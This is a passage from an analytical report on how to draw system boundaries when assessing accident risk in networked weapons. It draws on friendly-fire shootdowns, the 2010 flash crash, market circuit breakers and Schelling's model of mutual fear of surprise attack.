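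In semi-autonomous mode, the network no longer necessarily belongs in the loosely coupled half. If the operator sees only the shared track, and so cannot use the wait for approval, the network belongs near the middle of the vertical axis. If the operator has an independent camera and faces no penalty for refusing a target, it moves back down into the loosely coupled half but stays on the complex side.

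An assessor could not have reached these positions by averaging 40 ratings for single batteries. Leveson explains that engineers can analyse parts separately and combine the results only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops between them, and interact in ways that can be examined one pair at a time. The batteries in the coastal network stop operating independently as soon as they share a track.

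By the same reasoning, a path through the American network belongs on the complex side because it has many data sources, suppliers and updates. Its coupling should be looser than the coastal network's in automatic mode, because people act between the steps. How much looser depends on whether an approver who doubts a target has the time and the independent information to stop the attack.

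## Testing the network classification against recorded accidents

Mapping the wider boundary is worthwhile only if accidents have causes that examining the weapon alone would not reveal. Investigators have studied several mistaken attacks closely enough for an assessor to check this. For each attack, the assessor can list the causes found in the weapon and its crew, then those found only in the sensors, headquarters and other units around them. In most of these cases a person decided to fire, so they are better evidence about networks than about autonomy.

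### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of an airborne US AWACS radar aircraft was responsible for controlling both the fighters and the helicopters.

An investigator who looked only at the fighters would find that the pilots flew past the Black Hawks and mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-built helicopter that a Black Hawk with extra fuel tanks resembles. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook explains the accident at the individual, group and organisational levels, and then across all three.

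The fighter pilots had reason to expect an enemy. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, they were there to check the area for hostile aircraft, and the AWACS controller gave them no details of the helicopter flight because the day's flight schedule had none. When the fighters queried the helicopters electronically, the helicopters were using the code for flights outside the zone, because nobody had told the Army crews to change it on entering. Nobody on the AWACS objected in the roughly eight minutes between the fighters' first radar report and the first missile. Separate controllers had been handling the helicopters and the fighters, on different frequencies.

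The schedule was incomplete because headquarters had no procedure for telling the air force about Black Hawk missions, according to the encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. The night before, a colonel had called the responsible staff officer about this flight, but the staff apparently did not tell the fighter or AWACS units.

Snook attributes the accident to "practical drift", in which working habits slowly move away from the written rules. For example, fighters were supposed to check the zone each day before other aircraft entered, but the helicopters had got into the habit of entering earlier. The drift did little harm while the units seldom depended on one another. On 14 April they suddenly had to depend on one another, and each acted as if the others still followed the original rules.

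The operation's coupling is hard to score because it changed over time. The operation had run for about three years, and an assessor who measured its timing on an ordinary day would probably have called it loosely coupled. It became tightly coupled for a few minutes when pilots of armed fighters met aircraft they did not expect. A network's coupling score should therefore be based on the tightest coupling its units can foreseeably reach.

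Almost two years of investigation identified no single culprit. Leveson, Allen and Storey attributed the same shootdown to inadequate control over safety at each level of the organisation. Both studies support the wider boundary, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in both methods the analyst searches every level. The missing flight details are stronger evidence, because inspecting an F-15 could not have revealed them.

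### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy battery.

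Ding blames the way contractors developed the software, but the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss examined a much wider range of causes. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry's eight contributory factors. Several involve identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a radio query which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The last column of the table shows where an investigator would find each factor.

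| Factor | What the inquiry found | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | The software used very broad criteria, based on missiles from around the world and not on Iraq's | Battery |
| Rules of engagement | The rules did not stop a crew from firing at a wrongly classified aircraft | Battery's orders |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react fast and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Battery |
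| Autonomous operation | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Network |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had not loaded the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used | Battery, but the likely reason lies in the network |
| Tornado's IFF | The aircraft did not answer, probably because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning | Aircraft |
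| Routing | Planners had not allowed for the batteries' positions and arcs of fire | Network |
| Instructions | Guidance to aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading | Network |

An investigator who examined only the battery would have found a satisfying explanation in the first three rows, and it would have led to useful repairs. But those repairs would not have addressed the Tornado's silent fault or the planned route.

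The case also supports a high coupling score. The crew followed their rules and had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it, according to the inquiry.

It is harder to say whether it was a system accident. Several failures combined, and the fault in the aircraft was invisible to its crew, much like the open relief valve at Three Mile Island. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, said the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly in many training exercises. The Board could not understand why nobody had fixed it. The accident was therefore less surprising, even if nobody foresaw the full combination of failures.

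### Whether better links would have helped

Poor communications links contributed to this accident, so it does not fit a simple claim that connecting weapons to a network makes them more dangerous. The battery was without its communications equipment and could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even with its IFF silent.

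The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion about the whole force, finding that Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis ships could not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army asked for a way for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft.

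The inquiry's case for better links rests partly on its conclusion that the missing unencrypted codes made the accident more likely. That part is less certain, because if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft would not have answered in the unencrypted mode either.

The battery was still part of the larger system after it lost its data links. It no longer had the network's information, but its actions still affected the rest of the network, and it still depended on other people's aircraft to answer its queries, on a headquarters to send it codes, and on planners to keep friendly flights away from it. By the response-time test, the Tornado's IFF belongs inside the boundary, because its failure to reply led to a launch before anyone could find the fault.

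An assessor should therefore separate two meanings of "network": the units a system depends on, which add ways to fail, and the units it receives information from, which add chances to notice an error. The 40 coastal batteries had plenty of information, but it all came from one set of tracks. The Patriot battery had many dependencies and almost no information, which may be the worse position. The evidence about the Patriot battery comes mainly from the Tornado shootdown, since the Board's full report is classified and its public summary does not explain the F/A-18 shootdown separately.

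### Cases since 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg had many more links than the Patriot battery, and its crew wrongly believed those links were working. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, it was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. It fired a missile at each of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. One missile destroyed its target after the aircrew ejected, and the other missed by one or two plane-lengths.

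Much of what went wrong was on the ship. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Navy's investigators found that Link 16, the data link between ships and jets, and the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know the IFF was not working, and that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. The captain mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles.

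Other causes lay outside the ship. The air defence plan for that night had not reached every unit, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft when the Houthis responded sooner than expected. The radar aircraft overhead had a faulty radar. After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, the strike group's watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The Navy later found the IFF software problem across its ships, which makes it a potential common cause of failure.

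Investigators judged the captain's decision imprudent given the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also said that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Both findings can be true, and they give an assessor reason to also ask, for any network, how a crew learns that a link has stopped working.

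Much less is public about three US F-15E fighters lost over Kuwait in March 2026. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during an Iranian attack (Schogol, 2026, *3 F-15s crash in Kuwait in possible ‘friendly fire’ incident*). All six crew members survived. The Congressional Research Service lists the aircraft as friendly-fire losses (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*). Unnamed officials said that a Kuwaiti fighter jet had shot down at least one of them (Aydogan, 2026, *US F-15E pilot shot down above Iran had survived earlier downing*). A fighter pilot's mistake would belong to a different unit of analysis from a missile battery's. The official statements establish that friendly fire occurred but not how, so an assessor should leave this case unscored.

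The strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 involved a different part of the network. Two US Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The military's main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an American analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a separate system. Nothing in this account suggests a fault in the missiles, so an investigator who examined only the weapon would probably have learned nothing about the cause.

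The evidence is provisional. The Pentagon began an inquiry in March but had not released its results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff had expected the Maven software to catch outdated intelligence. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school itself, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (2026).

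On this account, Minab resembles the Tornado case, because a missing connection kept a useful warning from the people who needed it. But Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that, according to CNN's sources, the targeting databases did flag some records as out of date and senior commanders approved strikes anyway. If that is right, Perrow would probably exclude the strike for the same reason he excluded Bhopal. Even the word "accident" is in dispute, since a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

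### The reply from high-reliability theorists

High-reliability theorists would accept most of these findings but conclude that the units were badly prepared, and that a well-run organisation can operate the same kind of network safely. *Machine Failing* explains that they attribute safety to deference to experienced operators, a habit of learning from failures, and a structure that centralises authority at some times and delegates it at others. They use this last feature to answer Perrow's claim that no organisation can combine central and local control. Their best evidence is the safety record of the US Navy's nuclear-powered carriers and submarines, and some scholars have proposed the same model for managing autonomous weapons.

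The Gettysburg investigation gives them considerable support. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning sailors did not press their captain hard enough to reconsider. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group. One official told investigators that he would have liked a group exercise longer than two days, so units could find out what did not work and try something else. With that practice, the group might well have held its fire.

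The shootdown is awkward for the theory because it happened in a nuclear carrier's own strike group. On the same deployment the carrier collided with a merchant ship and lost two more jets, one of them after an arresting wire failed. Investigators linked that failure to poor maintenance, low manning and insufficient training. The group may not have been a high-reliability organisation at the time, but a defender could say that after any accident, which makes the theory as hard to disprove as Perrow's. The theory becomes testable if someone decides beforehand what counts as well prepared, using information such as the figure of 7 days out of 45, which was available before the shootdown.

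Training also has to cover the problems a crew will face. The British inquiry described the Patriot crew as fully trained. But according to an Army briefing, control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had faded. High-reliability theorists could fairly answer that crews should obviously have practised for false alarms. Perrow was concerned with combinations of failures that nobody thinks to put in an exercise.

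The Black Hawk case is a more serious difficulty for the theory, which credits experienced front-line operators who bypass a bureaucratic procedure when safety requires it. Snook's practical drift is the same sort of behaviour, but it led to an accident. The outcomes may have differed because a submarine's crew see one another's shortcuts and the results, whereas the helicopter, fighter and AWACS crews adapted separately. If so, the theory is more convincing for one ship or battery than for a network that joins several services, and perhaps several countries, shortly before a war. An assessor could reasonably give credit for training only where the units that must coordinate have recently trained together on the equipment they will fight with.

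### From a small error rate to expected accidents

Better training lowers the chance of a mistake in each encounter, but the number of encounters also matters. Let p be the chance that a battery wrongly fires at a friendly aircraft when the aircraft comes within its view, and let n be the number of such encounters. If the encounters are independent, the chance that none goes wrong is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one accident is:

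1 − (1 − p)^n

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot fire units, and estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If each unit saw each flight once, n would be 41,000 × 60 = 2,460,000. If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2,460,000, or about 91 per cent, and the expected number of accidents is 2.46. For a single battery that saw all 41,000 flights, the chance would be only about 4 per cent. A buyer who assessed only one battery could therefore accept a 4 per cent risk and still acquire a force that would probably shoot down a friendly aircraft within a month.

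The inputs are rough. The U.S. Army (2004) counted 54 batteries, but using that figure lowers the answer only to 89 per cent. A bigger problem is that the batteries were spread across eight countries, so many aircraft never came near most of them. Encounters are also not independent. An aircraft with a broken IFF set looks suspicious to every battery it passes, so mistakes tend to cluster around a few flights. For the same average number of accidents, clustering makes both an accident-free war and several losses at once more likely.

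The Patriot record can also produce very different accident rates, depending on what the accidents are counted against. The batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of their 11 engagements were mistakes, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gave as 18 per cent and called unacceptable. The same two accidents come to 1 in 20,500 flights, or fewer than one in a million encounters if the assumed total of 2.46 million is used.

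The 18 per cent figure is high partly because Iraq fired so few missiles at the areas the batteries were defending. If it had fired 90, and the batteries had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 2 per cent. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) describe a similar effect in the casualty figures. Friendly fire caused 6 of the 33 British deaths in the main phase of the war, and its share rises when the enemy kills fewer people. An assessor measuring the danger a battery poses to friendly aircraft should count its encounters with them, because the number of enemy missiles has little to do with that danger.

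Two accidents are too few to estimate a rate precisely, even with a good count of encounters. If accidents occur independently, a count of two is statistically compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 accidents for a war of that size, a thirtyfold range.

We also cannot tell from the accidents whether networks make mistakes more or less frequent, because investigators study events that end badly. They do not hold an inquiry when a data link identifies an aircraft correctly and the crew hold their fire. Comparing linked and poorly linked Patriot batteries in 2003 might help answer the question, but an analyst would need to know how many friendly aircraft each group tracked and how many it misclassified, including those that nobody fired at.

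## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Stock exchanges log every trade, including harmless ones, so researchers can compare an accident with the ordinary days before it. With the same kind of record, they could settle the question about linked and unlinked Patriot batteries. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices, which had already fallen that day, dropped another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly, with no news to explain either movement. The automated systems of competing firms had reacted to one another faster than people could follow, which is why writers on autonomous weapons use the crash as their model for a "flash war".

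The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints the official account's summary and a *New York Times* report.

### From the first sale to the recovery

The day began with bad news about European government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. New York time the Dow Jones average of large US companies was down about 2.5 per cent. Offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had also dwindled. The contract is in effect a bet on where the index will stand on a fixed date, and at $50 per index point each one was worth about $55,000. The total of the offers to buy waiting in the market's electronic order book, known as buy-side depth, indicates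 how much people can sell before the price falls sharply. E-mini depth had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Officials identified it to the *New York Times* as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. The sale was a hedge, which would gain if shares the company owned lost value. Its staff set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", and the sale took 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and it had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

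The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly and seldom hold much for long. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought. Each time they bought E-minis, they sold the shares in the index or SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that holds those shares and trades like a share. This spread the selling from the futures exchange in Chicago to the share markets. The high-frequency traders built up about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually hold, and sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The E-mini and SPY each fell about 3 per cent in four minutes.

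With few other buyers left, the high-frequency firms began passing the same contracts back and forth. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Buy-side depth fell to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, called Stop Logic, halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Stop Logic acts when a chain of orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way. During the pause, traders could place, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. It then held an auction to find a restarting price. Some buyers returned, and the E-mini began to recover shortly after trading resumed.

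Many individual shares kept falling. The systems of firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell them paused after unusual price moves so that staff could check whether the data were wrong or a catastrophe had happened. Some of these firms went back to manual trading and could not keep up, and a significant number left the market. Meanwhile, falling prices set off stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a share drops to a certain price. Some of these sellers could find only stub quotes, offers at absurd prices that dealers post to satisfy a duty to quote. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 by 2:50.

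By about 3:00 most prices had returned to normal. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds, made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 values. More than 98 per cent of the shares traded that afternoon changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

### The loop between volume and selling

The program set its selling rate according to trading volume, and its own sales raised that volume. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post published just after the official findings, attributes the crash to this loop. Volume was a poor guide to how many investors wanted to buy, because high-frequency traders were reselling contracts they had just bought, and each resale added to volume.

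As an invented example, suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the program sells 1,800 in the next. If rapid reselling doubles the volume to 40,000, the program sells 3,600, even though no additional investor wants to hold a contract. Those sales give the high-frequency firms more contracts to resell among themselves, which raises the volume again. Whether the disturbance grows or fades depends on how much reselling each sale produces.

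The program sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the crash. Before the pause, it sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at roughly 7,000 a minute, while prices were rising. The market absorbed the faster selling because buyers had come back, so fast selling alone was not enough to cause a fall. Anyone who had tested the program only in a market with plenty of buyers would probably have thought it safe.

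### The dispute over causes

The regulators blamed the large sale in an already nervous market. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold over 80,000 E-minis net, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. The program sold 35,000 of these, so without it buying would have slightly exceeded selling. That holds only if everyone else would have traded the same way, which is doubtful because some may have been selling in response to the falling price.

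The most detailed study of who traded is *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. They had confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. Among accounts that traded steadily but held little at any time, they classed the 16 busiest as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers. They measured how each group's holdings changed, second by second, as the price moved.

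During the crash, the High Frequency Traders tended to buy in the same seconds as the price rose and sell as it fell, as they had on the three days before, but the Market Makers' pattern changed. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 even if they had kept everything they bought. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

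This is good evidence that the firms did not malfunction or suddenly change their behaviour. It is weaker evidence about causes, because the data omit orders that never led to a trade, and the researchers did not claim that the link between holdings and prices was causal. Their agreement with the regulators is not independent confirmation, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC and the official account drew partly on an early version of their paper.

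Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, pointed to the links between markets. Using the large seller's own trading records as well as market data, they found that prices for the same shares on different exchanges had diverged just before the crash. The shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. At the worst moment, a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1 per cent less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Yueshen wrote in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that selling in the isolated E-mini market cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. Madhavan's 2012 study, *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, found that measures of how far trading was split between venues helped explain the extreme price moves, which fits this explanation.

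The regulators said that arbitrage spread the fall, while Menkveld and Yueshen argue that its breakdown made the fall worse. Both effects are possible because arbitrage, while it worked, carried selling into the share markets but also gave the seller access to buyers there. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and it comes from a single crash.

In 2015 US prosecutors named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in west London. Sarao used spoofing, placing orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would misjudge supply or demand. One of his programs typically kept five sell orders a few price steps above the best offer, and usually adjusted them within half a second when the market moved, so that nobody would accept them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he switched this program on about 14 times on 6 May, and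 while it ran, its orders averaged over 20 per cent of the sell side of the order book.

Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to one count of spoofing on a day in March 2014. He admitted pushing prices up or down thousands of times, but the facts he accepted do not include causing the flash crash. In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

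In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. They examined the order book to the millisecond, including orders that never led to a trade. Imbalances far from the current price, like those created by Sarao's layers of orders, had little or no relation to later price changes. A trader can still profit from a very small effect, because one price step in the E-mini is worth $12.50 a contract. Sarao could therefore have moved prices slightly on many days without being able to start a collapse. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out some unknown program that reacted to his orders.

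They also questioned what ended the crash. Reports of some SPY trades had been arriving later and later, and once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports carried a warning label. Prices recovered immediately afterwards. Perhaps traders came back because they could now tell which data were old, and the five-second pause mattered less than it seems. The finding was preliminary, but it weakens the best-known example of a successful circuit breaker.

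A large sale in a volatile market is still the best-supported explanation, since the regulators and Aldrich and colleagues both found it consistent with the data. It has not been proven, because researchers do not know the rules inside most of the trading programs active that day, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without the sale.

### What each boundary would have shown

Before the crash, a review of the selling company's program, the futures exchange or the whole market would have revealed something useful.

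| Unit reviewed | What reviewers could find | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Waddell & Reed's program | It has no limit on price or time | How much volume other firms add by reselling |
| The futures exchange | Reselling, shrinking depth, and how little the high-frequency firms are willing to hold | Share dealers switching off their systems, and trades at one cent |
| The whole market | Arbitrage carrying a fall between markets, and many separate pauses removing buyers together | Any firm's private rules that it does not disclose |

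Testers often run a trading program on recorded prices and volumes. The recorded volume cannot rise in response to the program's sales, so the feedback loop would never appear. The testers would have needed a simulation in which other traders reacted. The same problem arises when a weapon is tested against a fixed list of targets that do not respond to its launches.

The review of one company might still have prevented the crash. A price limit would have made the program slow down or stop as the E-mini fell, and an engineer could have recommended one without knowing about arbitrage. The wider analysis shows why the limit matters. It also shows that, even without this seller, another large sale could start a similar loop, and share dealers would still all switch off at once after a sudden fall.

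The exchange was the unit best able to act on the information it had. It could see all E-mini trading, and its safeguard paused that trading when no person could have reacted in time. But the pause did not stop the trades at one cent, because shares traded elsewhere. Each dealer's pause was a reasonable precaution for that firm, and the pauses did damage only because so many firms stopped buying at the same time.

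By Perrow's standards, the flash crash is a fairly good example of a system accident, because the parts mostly worked as designed but interacted in a way nobody expected. Someone who thinks the company's choice of settings was a gross error, especially since it had sold a similar amount more carefully before, could instead call the crash a component failure. But that would not explain why a sale of futures briefly drove Accenture's share price down to one cent.

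### Circuit breakers after 2010

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts an activity when it goes too far or too fast. US share markets had introduced a market-wide one after the 1987 crash, but it required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, and a fall of that size after 2:30 p.m. did not trigger a halt. In June 2010 the SEC approved breakers for individual shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved 10 per cent in five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes on every US exchange. The SEC extended the rule to more shares and some ETFs in September, and banned stub quotes later that year.

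Starting in 2013, the exchanges replaced these breakers with "limit up–limit down" bands, which prevent anyone from trading a share too far above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent either way, and twice as wide in the last 25 minutes of trading. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A new market-wide rule halts all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day.

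The new bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015. After a steep fall in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 dropped about 5 per cent soon after the US market opened, too little to trigger a market-wide halt. Individual breakers did halt trading, and SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. A large ETF that holds the shares in the S&P 500 briefly lost about a quarter of its value, several times more than the index. Arbitrageurs normally correct such a gap, but they could not work out what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were halted or had not yet opened. The halts also interrupted trading while prices were recovering.

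The rules that US regulators wrote to stop one kind of cascade had therefore helped to cause another kind. In 2017 the exchanges changed the procedure for reopening trading after a halt. The exchange that lists a share now extends the halt if its auction does not produce a price within set limits, and other exchanges wait for the listing exchange to reopen trading in the share.

A similar problem can arise when only one of several connected markets halts. On 7 October 2016 the British pound fell about 9 per cent against the dollar in early Asian trading and then regained much of the loss. An inquiry by the Bank for International Settlements found that a halt in pound futures in Chicago may have worsened the fall. Some banks used the futures price to check their own quotes, and when that price disappeared they withdrew from the larger currency market, which was still open.

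The market-wide breaker first halted trading under its new thresholds in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The S&P 500 fell 7 per cent on four days that month. Each time, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and the fall did not reach 13 per cent before the close. An industry working group concluded the next year that the halts had worked as intended. In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, the index fell 4.8 per cent one day and 6.0 per cent the next, which was not enough to trigger the breaker.

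Circuit breakers can also fail. On 3 June 2024 a fault in the shared system that publishes the price bands mistakenly halted trading in about 40 stocks. The displayed price of Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares fell from over $600,000 to $185, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled the erroneous trades. A rater who draws a boundary around a market should therefore include its circuit breakers as another component that many others depend on.

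Cryptocurrency markets have no common circuit breaker to halt trading. On 10 October 2025 prices fell sharply after Trump threatened further tariffs on China, and trading platforms automatically closed the positions of customers who had bet with borrowed money. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of these forced closures within a day. Many of them were sales, which lowered prices and forced further sales. A common halt would not necessarily have helped, because the customers would still have owed the money when trading resumed.

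### When an approaching halt speeds up selling

Traders know the thresholds, and this can change what they do before a halt. As the price nears a threshold, more people who need to sell that day hurry to do so before trading stops, and their sales make the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In a 2024 article, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and colleagues modelled how this could happen even among fully rational investors. Optimistic investors in the model borrow money to buy shares. This is safe only while they can sell quickly if prices fall, which a halt would prevent. As the threshold approaches, they reduce their holdings early, leaving pessimists to set the price. The breaker narrows the range of prices over the day, but it makes prices more volatile near the threshold and raises the chance of reaching it.

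China provides the best-known real case. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The index reached both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it hit 5 per cent within 15 minutes of opening, then reached 7 per cent only a couple of minutes after the pause ended. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening and acknowledged that it had had some magnet effect.

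Share prices were already falling for other reasons, so the Chinese case does not show how much of the selling the breaker caused. The American working group found no significant magnet effect in March 2020. The spacing of the thresholds may explain part of the difference. When Chinese trading resumed after a halt, a further fall of 2 percentage points would end trading until the next day. In the American market, it took a further fall of 6 points to trigger another 15-minute halt and 13 to close the market for the day.

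## Treating both sides' forces as one system

The rival firms in the flash crash traded on the same exchanges and saw the same prices. Hostile armed forces share no exchange, data link or rulebook, but they can still form one system because each side watches what the other does and reacts to it, and the other side then reacts in turn. This two-sided system is the largest of the three units a rater might put on the accident-risk chart, and the only one that no single organisation controls.

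### How enemies become connected

Suppose the coastal battery guards a strait and an enemy frigate with automatic defences patrols outside it. The battery raises its launchers when a warship comes within 30 kilometres, and fires at any ship whose fire-control radar locks on to it. The frigate locks on to any launcher that rises, and fires back at any launch. Each rule would seem prudent to the force that wrote it. If the frigate crosses the 30-kilometre line while turning to avoid a fishing boat, the battery raises its launchers, the frigate locks on to them, the battery fires, and the frigate fires back.

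| Seconds | Event | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The battery raises its launchers | A warship is within 30 kilometres |
| 6 | The frigate locks on | Launchers have risen |
| 10 | The battery fires its first missile | A radar has locked on |
| 16 | The frigate fires back | It has detected a launch |
| 30 | The battery's operator stops it, after four launches | The operator needs 20 seconds from the first launch |

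No component has failed, and the two forces are not physically connected. Both logs are accurate, but the battery's log records a warship approaching and locking on, while the frigate's log records the battery raising its launchers and then firing a missile, so each government could sincerely accuse the other of starting the fight.

For the chain to continue, each side has to detect the other's move, have a rule for responding to it, and respond in a way the other can detect. A secret order to a submarine, for example, can't trigger a response from the other side until the submarine moves. The chain escapes human control only if the responses come before anyone can intervene. If the frigate's captain had to approve a lock-on and took a minute to decide, the battery's operator would have had time to lower the launchers. A side that responds slowly therefore delays the whole exchange, but it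 also risks being hit while it decides.

Altmann and Sauer go further in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), arguing that this kind of escalation would not happen if only one side had autonomous weapons. That is reasonable for exchanges that take a split second. But people can escalate through the same feedback loop more slowly, and strategists were studying this long before anyone wrote about autonomous weapons.

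### Schelling's burglar

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. The paper became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In the later reprint (Schelling, 1980), the chapter begins with an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. A small initial danger could apparently multiply through these layers of suspicion.

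To test this, Schelling gave each side a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. The table shows one side's expected payoff from each choice if the other means to hold back but may attack anyway.

| Chance that the other side attacks anyway | Value of holding back | Value of attacking |
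|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |

If the danger from each side is below 0.5, both do better by holding back, and both can see this. If the danger from either side exceeds 0.5, its opponent does better by attacking first. The side that poses the danger can foresee this, so it attacks too. The known risks are either enough to start a war or not, and layers of suspicion don't gradually add to them.

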